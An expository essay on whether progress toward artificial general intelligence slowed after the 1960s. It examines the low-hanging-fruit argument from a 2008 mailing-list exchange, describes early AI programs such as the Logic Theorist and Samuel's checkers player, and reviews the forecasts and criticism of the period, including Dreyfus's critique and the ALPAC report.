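# Did progress toward artificial general intelligence slow after the 1960s? Low-hanging fruit, diminishing returns and what research money can buy

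## The claim that the easy ideas in AI were used up early

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Many researchers were aiming for this when AI became a field in the 1950s, and by the early 1960s they had programs that proved theorems, played checkers, answered questions in English and learned to recognise letters. General intelligence did not follow for decades. One explanation is the low-hanging-fruit argument: a field finds its easiest ideas first, so later ideas each take more effort. Others have blamed weak computers, misdirected research or a shortage of money. Which explanation is right affects what a research budget for AGI could buy.

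Most of the argument appears in a short exchange on an AGI mailing list in September 2008. Steve Richfield proposed spending about a billion dollars, in small amounts, on every differing approach to see where the low-hanging fruit was. The results would guide the spending of later billions, and Richfield doubted that success would take a trillion. Matt Mahoney, who wrote text-compression software, replied that researchers had already picked the low-hanging fruit by the early 1960s. As evidence, Mahoney listed 18 works on neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples), translation, theorem proving, game playing, handwriting and speech recognition, and theory. Later work, in Mahoney's view, was mostly incremental. Mahoney added that Google and Microsoft had strong incentives to develop AI and billions to spend, so maybe the problem really was hard.

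Twelve of the 18 works date from 1956 to 1961. The oldest is a 1943 paper on neurons and logic, and the newest is a 1967 survey of language processing that covered 72 systems from before 1965. The list is evidence of a burst of early work. To establish that progress then slowed, Mahoney would have needed a list for 1965 to 2008 drawn up by the same rules, but Mahoney covered those years in one sentence.

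Richfield and Mahoney also seem to have meant different things by low-hanging fruit. Richfield meant any approach that nobody had properly tried and that would be cheap to test, and Mahoney meant the first example of each kind of program. Every major branch of AI could have had its first example by 1963 while many cheap approaches remained untried.

### Three claims in one reply

Mahoney's reply conflates three claims: progress toward AGI slowed after the early 1960s, it slowed because the easy ideas had run out, and a modest sum of money therefore cannot produce AGI. People who accept the first claim tend to accept the other two, but neither inference is safe.

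The historical claim depends on what counts as progress. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008) called the AI project a tale of failure by the standards its pioneers had set, and quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who forecast in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem "within a generation". The same article granted that the field had done much better with narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a small family of tasks, such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. American Heritage recounts that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave up their General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve any problem that yields to human rules of thumb, as overambitious in 1967. Progress halted around then if only general systems count, but not if chess programs count too.

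By 2008 the people still pursuing general AI called it artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI-08, the first conference on the subject, met in Memphis six months before the exchange, and its organisers described AGI research as the "original and ultimate goal of AI". *Early Retirement* (2009), a Foresight Institute post on the next year's conference, explained AGI as essentially what "AI" had meant before 1980.

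Definitions of AGI still differ, which affects how far away it looks. *Learning to Play* (2026) defines AGI as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but acknowledges that the term is even less well defined than AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a lower standard of at least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. AI could meet this definition years before it meets the first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports scores on a framework with ten cognitive domains, where OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) got 27% and GPT-5 (2025) got 57%. The models did well at mathematics and reading but badly at long-term memory, which makes it hard to draw a clear line between narrow and general AI.

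*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more radical objection, that human abilities are not general either, so a human standard cannot measure generality. Shane Legg, who popularised the term AGI with Ben Goertzel, had earlier written with Marcus Hutter about "universal intelligence" for a similar reason. The objection may be right as philosophy, but a human standard is good enough for an argument about funding, because the funders hoped to buy a machine that could do people's intellectual work.

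### How ideas can get harder to find while progress holds up

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort yields less than the one before it. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress site, gives the example of a car plant whose owner doubles the workers but adds no machines, and so does not get twice as many cars. In research, the effort is mostly people's time, and research productivity is the progress made per unit of effort. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that in many economic models, long-run growth is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Growth can therefore hold steady while one factor falls, if the other rises enough.

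Suppose a field has 100 researchers in 1960, who together make 10 advances a year, and 1,000 researchers in 1990, who also make 10 a year. Productivity per researcher has fallen tenfold. A historian who counts advances would find no slowdown, but a funder would find that each advance takes 100 researcher-years instead of 10. If productivity had fallen that far and the field had only 500 researchers in 1990, it would make 5 advances a year.

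| Imaginary field | Researchers | Advances per researcher per year | Advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1990, much larger field | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1990, enormous field | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1990, after funders halve the field | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |

Suppose AI had 100 researchers in 1960. If it now has 10,000 and ideas are ten times harder to find, progress is ten times faster than it was then. If it instead has 50 and ideas are as easy to find as before, progress has halved. In the second case, progress has slowed, but not because the easy ideas were used up.

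Computer chips have improved at a steady rate even as research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density on the schedule of Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The industry kept up the pace by adding researchers. *Draft for comment* concludes more generally that ideas do get harder to find, but that this alone does not imply stagnation.

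The same essay gives two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. Research may resemble a random search in which a new find only counts if it beats the best one so far, so the odds worsen as the best one improves. Or the burden of knowledge may grow, so that researchers must study longer to reach the frontier and specialise more once there. The burden of knowledge fits AI in 1965 poorly, because the field was about ten years old and there was little to read. Random search fits better, but it yields a slowdown only while people keep searching the same space. A much faster computer or a new source of data lets researchers test ideas that nobody could have tested before.

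It is also unclear how to count advances. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds at least five ways of measuring research productivity in the literature, which do not rise and fall together, and reports that some scholars dispute that there has been a long decline at all. Genewein and colleagues think it likely that AI research, like other research, gets harder as the field matures, but say it is unclear whether the field already faces a slowdown. AI systems that do research themselves might raise productivity before a slowdown sets in.

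Their report also bears on Mahoney's remark that the later work was mostly incremental. Since 2012 the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance at recognising images has fallen about threefold a year, a rate that would compound to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. Genewein and colleagues attribute most such gains to the accumulation of many small changes, and only a few to breakthroughs. These figures come from a recent and very well-funded period, so they are no evidence about the 1970s, but they do show that incremental progress can be fast.

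Mahoney's own later writing is hard to reconcile with the view that researchers had used up the easy ideas by the early 1960s. Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, recalls proposing in 1999 that text prediction is all a program needs to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Developers of today's chatbots begin by training a large network to predict text. So at least one very important idea was either still waiting to be found in 1999 or had been around for longer without anyone acting on it.

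### From harder ideas to what money can buy

Even if the explanatory claim is true and the easy ideas did run out, the practical claim also depends on how many ideas are left to find. In the imaginary field of 1990, an advance takes 100 researcher-years. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, one advance costs $10 million. If AGI is 50 advances away, the bill is $500 million, which Richfield's billion would cover. If it is 5,000 advances away, the bill is $50 billion. Either figure could rise if productivity kept falling along the way. But a tenfold drop in productivity doesn't show whether AGI is 50 advances away or 5,000.

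Mahoney conceded something close to this in a later message to the list, explaining that the very large sum estimated for AGI was the cost of several billion human-level intelligences, not of one. Mahoney added that the evidence did not rule out cheaper routes, though probably not through logic-based programs, and that early progress does not predict success. This last point also weakens the historical claim, because if the early programs did not show how near AGI was, the pace of 1956 to 1961 is a bad baseline for judging later decades.

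The practical claim can also be true when the explanatory one is false. AGI might always have needed so much computing that no modest grant could have paid for it in 1965 or in 2008, whatever the supply of ideas. Economists have a similar disagreement about economic growth. Robert Gordon expects the slowdown to last, while Tyler Cowen, whose book on stagnation also uses the image of low-hanging fruit, treats it as temporary.

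### The rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Mahoney ended by guessing that the problem is hard. Brooks (2018), a roboticist, agreed. He took the distance still to go as evidence that the goal is very hard, not that researchers lacked effort or brilliance. This differs slightly from the claim that the easy ideas ran out, because a goal can be hard throughout, with no early stock of easy ideas to exhaust. On that reading, the programs of 1960 came quickly because they were narrow, and they were never early progress toward AGI.

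Other explanations do not involve the supply of ideas. Computers may have been too small and slow for ideas that were already good enough. Researchers may have turned from the general problem to narrower ones they could finish. Funders may have cut the money. Or the field may have used the wrong methods, above all by writing knowledge into programs by hand when programs could have learned it from data.

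Mahoney had argued for some of these too. In October 2007, eleven months before the exchange with Richfield, Mahoney told the same list that in hindsight the field had lacked enough hardware, but that nobody at any point since the 1950s had known this at the time. Earlier that year, in *Google Founder*, a discussion of whether brute force would solve AI, Mahoney (2007) argued that it is easier to program a learning model and train it than to program the knowledge directly. In another message to the list, Mahoney wrote that statistical methods could do in minutes or hours the work of Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Minsky blamed the researchers' choice of problem. The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003) reports that Minsky called AI "brain-dead since the 1970s" and accused researchers of giving up on a fully autonomous thinking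 machine while graduate students wasted three years of their lives soldering robots.

Each explanation implies different evidence. If computers were the obstacle, an old method should start to work when rerun unchanged on a much faster machine. If funding cuts were the obstacle, total output should have fallen with the number of researchers, but output per researcher should have held steady, and laboratories that kept their money should have carried on as before. If researchers had turned away from general systems, there should be few serious attempts at them after the 1960s, and a large, well-funded attempt that failed would count against this explanation. If bad methods were the obstacle, progress should jump when someone changes the method but keeps the same budget and machines. The low-hanging-fruit argument is strongest if output per researcher fell even where people had money, fast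 machines and a steady interest in the general problem.

The remark about Google and Microsoft is the only evidence about funding in the 2008 exchange, and it doesn't show that either company spent billions on AGI. A company with billions to spend and a reason to want AGI could still have put the money into narrow products that would bring in revenue sooner.

A shortage of computing power and a shortage of ideas are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart, because an idea that only works on a large machine looks like a bad idea on a small one. A researcher in 1970 could have tried every approach that ran on the computers of the day, watched them all fail, and honestly concluded that the good ideas were gone. Another could have blamed the same failures on the machines. The second researcher would have expected the trouble to ease as computers got cheaper, even if nobody had a new idea,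 while the first would have expected cheaper computers to change little.

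## What AI programs could do by the mid-1960s

Mahoney's list of early work consists of first examples, which can be a proposed method, a method that worked on a toy problem, or a program that matched people who are good at the task. By 1965 AI had plenty of proposals and a fair number of working demonstrations, but very few programs that could challenge a skilled person.

Most of the field's agenda was written down before almost any of its programs existed. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a study of "artificial intelligence", a phrase that Brooks credits to McCarthy. They proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College looking for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was that people could not yet write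 programs that made full use of the computers they had.

### Theorems in logic and geometry

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw finished the Logic Theorist in 1956. It proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", by working backwards from the theorem to be proved. First it tried to turn an axiom or an earlier theorem into the target by substituting one expression for another. If that failed, it looked for a known result "A implies B" in which B was the target, and tried to prove A. For a target of the form "A implies C", it could also look for a known "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C".

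One of its easier theorems was "if p implies not-p, then not-p". The proof starts from the axiom "if A or A, then A". Substituting not-p for A gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In this system "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

The Logic Theorist's makers tested it on the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. It found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

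Proving these theorems turned out to be easy for a computer with the right method. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), the logician Hao Wang reported that his program had proved 220 propositional theorems in three minutes on an IBM 704, or about 37 minutes including the time to read in the problems and print the results. The program broke each formula apart at its connectives until it could check the remaining pieces directly, a method that always gives an answer in propositional logic. Wang went on to prove all of the nearly 400 theorems in *Principia* that belong strictly to logic. The 704 was faster than the machine Newell and Simon used, which gave Wang a small advantage in speed, but his method also didn't miss any of the theorems. Newell and Simon could fairly reply that they wanted to study how people search for proofs, and that most of mathematics has no such guaranteed procedure.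 Still, a better method had greatly improved on the Logic Theorist's results within four years, which one wouldn't expect in a field that was running out of ideas.

Newell, Simon and Shaw's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), kept its problem-solving method separate from the details of any particular problem. A user described the objects in a problem and the allowed moves, and supplied a table of which moves reduce each kind of difference between objects. GPS compared the current object with the goal, chose a difference and looked up a move to reduce it. If the move couldn't be applied to the current object, GPS set a new goal of changing the object so that it could.

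In one published example, GPS starts with "R, and (not-P implies Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P), and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so it swaps them. The starting expression also has "implies" where the goal has "or", so GPS looks up a rule that turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". It then swaps P and Q to get "Q or P".

By the end of the 1960s GPS had solved eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. It was general in that it used the same method for all eleven. But a person had to write the description and table of differences for each one, and that took most of the hard thinking. GPS couldn't work out the objects and differences from an ordinary account of a new problem.

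Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, about 20,000 instructions long, ran on the IBM 704 and proved its first theorem in early spring 1959. It worked backwards. To prove that two angles are equal, it listed facts that would establish this, such as the congruence of two triangles, and then facts that would establish each of those. These lists grow very quickly, so Gelernter had the program check each subgoal against a diagram, as students do. The diagram was stored as coordinates for the points, and the program discarded any subgoal that was false in it.

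Gelernter's geometry program solved a large number of problems from high-school textbooks and final examinations. He doubted that any but the brightest students could have solved the hardest ones with the same vocabulary and the same stock of proved theorems. Of the early theorem provers, this one came closest to a human standard that an outsider would recognise. But school geometry is a small subject with a few kinds of object, and it is one of the few subjects where a program can quickly check most steps against a diagram to see whether they are worth trying.

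### How Samuel's checkers program taught itself

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who worked on machine learning in his spare time, chose checkers because its rules are simple but no computer could calculate the whole game. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^40 choices, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. Possibilities multiply in this way as a problem grows, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion.

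Since the program could not search to the end of the game, it needed a way to judge unfinished positions. It used a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + (w1 × t1) + (w2 × t2) + … + (w16 × t16)

Each *t* is the difference between the two sides on one feature of the board, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many kings it has in the centre, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. To define the aim of the game, Samuel fixed the piece advantage himself, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers.

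The program normally looked three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending, up to a limit of 20. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose the machine can play move A or move B. The opponent's replies to A lead to scores of +20 and −7, and the replies to B lead to +3 and +5. A competent opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −7, so the program plays B and gives the current position a score of +3. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

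Samuel's program learned by comparing two estimates. It stored the score that the weighted sum had given to the position at its last move. One move later, it looked ahead and calculated a backed-up score, like the +3 above. The difference between the two, which Samuel called delta, showed how far off the first estimate had been. Looking ahead is usually more accurate than scoring a position directly, so the program could check its formula against a somewhat better estimate without a teacher supplying the right answers.

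Say the remembered score was +10 and the backed-up score is +30, so that delta is +20. The earlier position was better than it had seemed, and any feature that had contributed a positive amount deserves more credit. For each feature the program kept a number *C* between −1 and +1, a running record of how often the sign of the feature's contribution matched the sign of delta. After each move it applied the rule

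new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

where *s* is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. *N* was 16 at the start and rose in steps to 256, so that the record became harder to move as evidence built up. With *N* at 16, a feature with *C* at 0.40 would go up to 0.4375 after a match and down to 0.3125 after a mismatch.

The weights came from these records. The feature with the largest *C* got the largest weight, and the other weights were smaller by powers of two. After 42 games, the leading feature, a combination of mobility and control of the centre, had a *C* of 0.45 and a weight of 2^18. The twelfth feature had a *C* of 0.10 and a weight of 2^4, 16,384 times smaller.

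The program could also change which features it used. Samuel had supplied 38, of which 16 were active at a time. Each move, the active feature with the weakest record got a mark against it. After eight marks, it went to the bottom of the reserve list and the feature at the top replaced it. In self-play, a learning version called Alpha played a frozen version called Beta. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. If Alpha failed three times, the program treated it as stuck and set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero to force a change.

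In its first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly in the first seven, and by the end people described it as better than average, but its learning was erratic. It still hadn't learned to win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. A large positive delta often meant only that the opponent had blundered, so Samuel made the program learn less from positive deltas than from negative ones. In 28 more games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel concluded that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it.

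Samuel also tried rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their scores. If a three-move search ended at a position whose stored score came from an earlier three-move search, the program in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions it played good openings, but Samuel thought it would need at least 20 times as many to improve its middle game much.

The largest gap was that Samuel had to supply the list of features. He wanted the program to invent its own, but had found no satisfactory way to do it. In 1959 he believed that his tests had "reached the stage of diminishing returns". Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported no progress on this problem, but considerable progress on search. A technique called alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already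 examined. In the example above, a program that had looked at B first could drop A on finding the −7 reply, without looking at the other reply. If there are eight choices at every turn, looking ten moves ahead means examining about a billion positions, which takes more than 1,000 hours. If the program examines the moves in a perfect order, pruning cuts this to about 66,000 positions and five minutes.

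The better program could occasionally beat a strong player, but not the best players. In 1965 it lost all four games it played by mail against the world checkers champion, W. F. Hellman, though it drew a hurried game against him over the board.

In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel wrote that his hopes for the 1967 learning method "were never realized", because even players below master level found ways to lead the program into positions that it played very badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method. He planned instead to get checkers masters to explain why they rejected bad moves and to store their answers. This was reasonable given 25 years of his own evidence, but later game programs succeeded by learning more rather than by storing more advice.

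### Recognising letters and shapes

In 1959 Samuel wrote that a programmer would have to rewrite his program for every new task. He expected neural networks, by contrast, to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought there was "a long way to go" before they were practical.

The best-known neural network of the time was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. A grid of light sensors feeds a layer of units through random connections, and each unit switches on if enough of its sensors are on. A final unit adds up the weights of the units that are on, and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The perceptron learns by changing these weights, and only after a mistake. For example, if two units are on with weights of +2 and −3, the total is −1. If it should have been positive, adding 1 to each weight gives +3 and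 −2, so the total becomes +1 and the perceptron now gets that picture right.

In a demonstration for the US Navy in 1958, a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 learned, after 50 trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. A later machine with 400 photocells and 512 units in the middle layer learned to recognise letters. Newspapers reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence one day. The gap between the idea and what the machine could do was probably the widest of the period. The perceptron's rule for correcting errors was sound, but it trained only the last set of weights. The random connections before them stayed fixed, and nobody had a good way to train several layers at once. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved some of the limits of simple networks in their book *Perceptrons*.

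Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler worked on the problem that Samuel had failed to solve. Their pattern recogniser, from the early 1960s, started with no features. It took a picture on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and made templates of 5 by 5 cells, at random or by copying a patch of the picture. It slid each template across the picture and recorded how often and where it matched. Then it compared these measurements with those stored for each known pattern and named the closest. When it was wrong, it changed the weights of its templates, discarded the ones that hadn't helped and made new ones. Uhr and Vossler tried it on hand-printed letters, simple drawings and pictures of speech sounds.

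This program classified small, separate patterns from small sets. It could not take dictation or read a letter in ordinary handwriting, so its place under handwriting and speech recognition in Mahoney's list makes it sound more capable than it was. It does show that a program could find some of its own features in a tiny picture.

### Translating and answering questions

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Each word in its 250-word dictionary had code numbers, and six rules used the codes of neighbouring words to decide whether to swap two words, which of two English meanings to choose, or whether to drop or insert a word. The organisers had picked the sentences to suit the dictionary and rules, so the demonstration did not test the method on other text. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, nevertheless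 predicted that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

Nine years later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the results mediocre. Programs could translate, but rather poorly and with frequent errors, and he thought first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of what the text meant. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this judgement in a review of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 1966 an official US report found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to.

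The Baseball program did handle meaning, in a very small world. Green, Wolf and colleagues (1961), in *Baseball*, stored the month, day, place, teams and scores of every American League game for one year, and let people ask about them in English on punched cards. To answer "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?", the program looked up each word in a dictionary, marked off the phrases, found the subject and object of the verb, and produced a list:

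- Place = ?
- Team = Red Sox
- Month = July
- Day = 7

It then searched the season for a game that matched the last three lines, and read off the place. Harder questions took several passes. For "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", it listed the teams that played on each day in July, counted the teams for each day, found the days with eight, and counted those days.

The Baseball program could answer millions of different questions, but each question could have only one clause and could not include "and", "or", "not" or "most". The program also could not tell whether the Red Sox had ever won six games in a row. Green and colleagues described these limits as temporary and expected no great difficulty in removing most of them. They were more cautious about ambiguity, because they could think of five meanings for "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" and the right one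 depends on context that the program didn't have. Nearly all of the program's understanding was in a dictionary that people had written for one season of one sport.

### Which ideas lasted

| Program | Main idea | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | Search backwards from the goal using rules of thumb | Exact methods replaced it for simple logic; backward search survived in other theorem provers |
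| General Problem Solver | Choose moves that reduce differences from the goal | Its makers gave up on it as a general system; robot planners of the early 1970s reused the method |
| Gelernter's geometry program | Discard subgoals that are false in a diagram | Reiter extended it to other kinds of theorem in 1972 |
| Samuel's checkers program | Improve a scoring formula through self-play | Samuel stopped; the approach returned in reinforcement learning |
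| Perceptron | Correct the weights after each mistake | Funding almost disappeared after 1969; neural networks later returned |
| Uhr and Vossler's recogniser | Let the program invent small feature detectors | Learned detectors became standard in neural networks for images |
| Georgetown translation | Hand-written dictionary and rules | Researchers replaced it with programs that learn from translated texts |
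| Baseball | Turn an English question into a database search | The aim survived; hand-written dictionaries gave way to trained language models |

Hand-written knowledge did worst, though it had produced some of the most impressive demonstrations. Ideas about search lasted and spread. Brooks points out that tree search, which game programs introduced, was important in almost all early AI and is now a basic tool of computer science. He also traces reinforcement learning, in which a program improves from the results of its own actions, from the early game programs to AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Gelernter's use of a diagram was less prominent in later work, but Reiter (1972), in *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, took the geometry program as a prototype and worked out how to apply the technique outside geometry.

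The learning programs looked weakest around 1960 but later improved the most. This counts against the idea that researchers had already made the easy discoveries, because the date of a method's first example doesn't show when the method will become useful. Mahoney could answer that this helps his case, since if the important methods of 2016 existed in some form by 1963, later work was mostly improvement. But the improvements included some large ideas, such as the method for training networks with several layers that researchers developed in the 1980s. Getting from a perceptron that could tell left from right to a program that could recognise a face took more than refinement.

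### The forecasts

The early results encouraged some famous forecasts. In a 1957 talk Simon said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which ended up taking 40.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, repeatedly revised his guesses about when machine intelligence would arrive. In 1959 he thought a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not be built within 100 years. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means somewhere between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 he expected a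 machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 15 years later than the central date of his 1959 guess.

In 1961, at age 33, Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". His 1967 forecast of success within a generation was less hedged. It appears in his own book, so it doesn't depend on a journalist's notes.

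Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that the best-known forecasts are often less extreme than their reputation. He concluded that the hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the standard examples are poor evidence of it. One is Simon's statement in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual jobs, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, and people can keep it in some jobs even if machines can do all of them, so Simon may have meant the statement literally.

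The case against the 1970 *Life* magazine article is much stronger. In it, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, the robot described in the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and he gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky's own memory is uncertain too. He later said that at the time he had believed McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser couldn't find any version of that line from before 1977. It is safest to leave out the *Life*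 quotation and judge Minsky by his own book.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), argue that the Dartmouth plan looked sensible on the evidence of 1955. Computers could already do mathematics that people regarded as highly skilled, and there was no obvious reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. They add that it would have been just as plausible, even then, to suppose that the early successes were low-hanging fruit and progress would soon get much harder. Mahoney gave this explanation in 2008, but it was available before most of the programs on his list existed.

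Some well-informed people doubted the forecasts at the time. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that most of the work was experimental, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances from rules of thumb over the next 10 or 20 years, but thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Minsky thought it still possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it.

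The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% only after more than 50 years. Opinions varied much more than the famous quotations suggest.

Muehlhauser also thinks he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. If he had spent more than 40 hours on it as an analyst for a big funder, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that this is easy to think after seeing the next 50 years, but Shannon and Pierce reached their opinions without that hindsight.

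## The first arguments that progress had stalled, and the cuts that followed, 1965–1975

Shannon and Pierce expressed their doubts briefly, in a panel discussion and a few paragraphs of a survey. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much longer case that AI had already stalled. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert through Stuart to assess its AI programme, which Newell and Simon led.

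### Dreyfus on early success and stagnation

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided the field into game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that the first three each had quick success on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start.

Chess was Dreyfus's most detailed case. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board, and in 1957 an IBM program played two passable amateur games. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote a program that lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus concluded that the only improvement in nine years was that a machine now played badly on a full-sized board. In theorem proving, Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory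 within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. Bar-Hillel recalled that researchers solved so many problems early on that a working system seemed very close. But these were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed". This is the low-hanging-fruit argument, applied to one branch of AI nearly fifty years before Mahoney applied it to the whole field.

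Dreyfus also thought the optimists had a bad definition of progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a well-known anthology of AI papers, had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flying to the moon. He cited people who praised the Baseball program as a step toward discovering how understanding works. Writers later called this mistake the first-step fallacy.

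Dreyfus saw two ways to read diminishing returns. AI might be like a vehicle approaching the speed of light, which is going the right way although each gain is harder than the last. Or it might be like a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who will never get there. Dreyfus thought it was the second, because people seemed to do something that the programs left out. Simon had published a record of a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that one of his opponent's pieces was undefended and only then worked through moves and replies. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out", and it was all the programs did. He argued that the player hadn't checked every piece in turn, even unconsciously, and that cues from the whole board had drawn his attention to one part of it. He made similar arguments about seeing what is essential in a problem and about coping with ambiguity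 in language.

So Dreyfus and Mahoney agreed that progress had slowed, but Dreyfus blamed the method. If he was right, more money for the same kind of program would bring little progress, but a different kind of machine might do much better. He expected further progress in the harder areas to require such a machine, and the only prototype he could point to was the human brain.

Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report fifty years later and judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He found that AI researchers hardly responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus made it easier to misrepresent by calling things impossible for a digital computer when he meant impossible for a computer programmed in the style of the time.

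Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote one of the few long replies to Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he accused Dreyfus of reviving an old game of generating curious arguments about AI. One chapter, "Liars?", addresses the charge that Simon had hidden his difficulties. Dreyfus had written that Newell, Shaw and Simon kept silent for three years about their chess program's defeats while others repeated claims about how well it played.

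In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and lost. His critics enjoyed this, but he had only written that no program could play even amateur chess, which was a fair judgement in 1965, and not that none ever would. The game does count against his claim that chess programs had stagnated, because seven years earlier one had lost to a child who was new to the game. Counting out was eventually enough for chess, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. The man in the tree represents a method that cannot reach its goal, but in 1965 slow progress alone didn't show which methods were like that.

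### The verdict on machine translation

In 1964 the US agencies that paid for machine translation asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. Pierce, whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to persuade at the 1961 panel, chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and cost about twice as much because people had to correct the output. It also found no shortage of human translators. It recommended that the government fund research on language and computers as a science, along with tools to help human translators.

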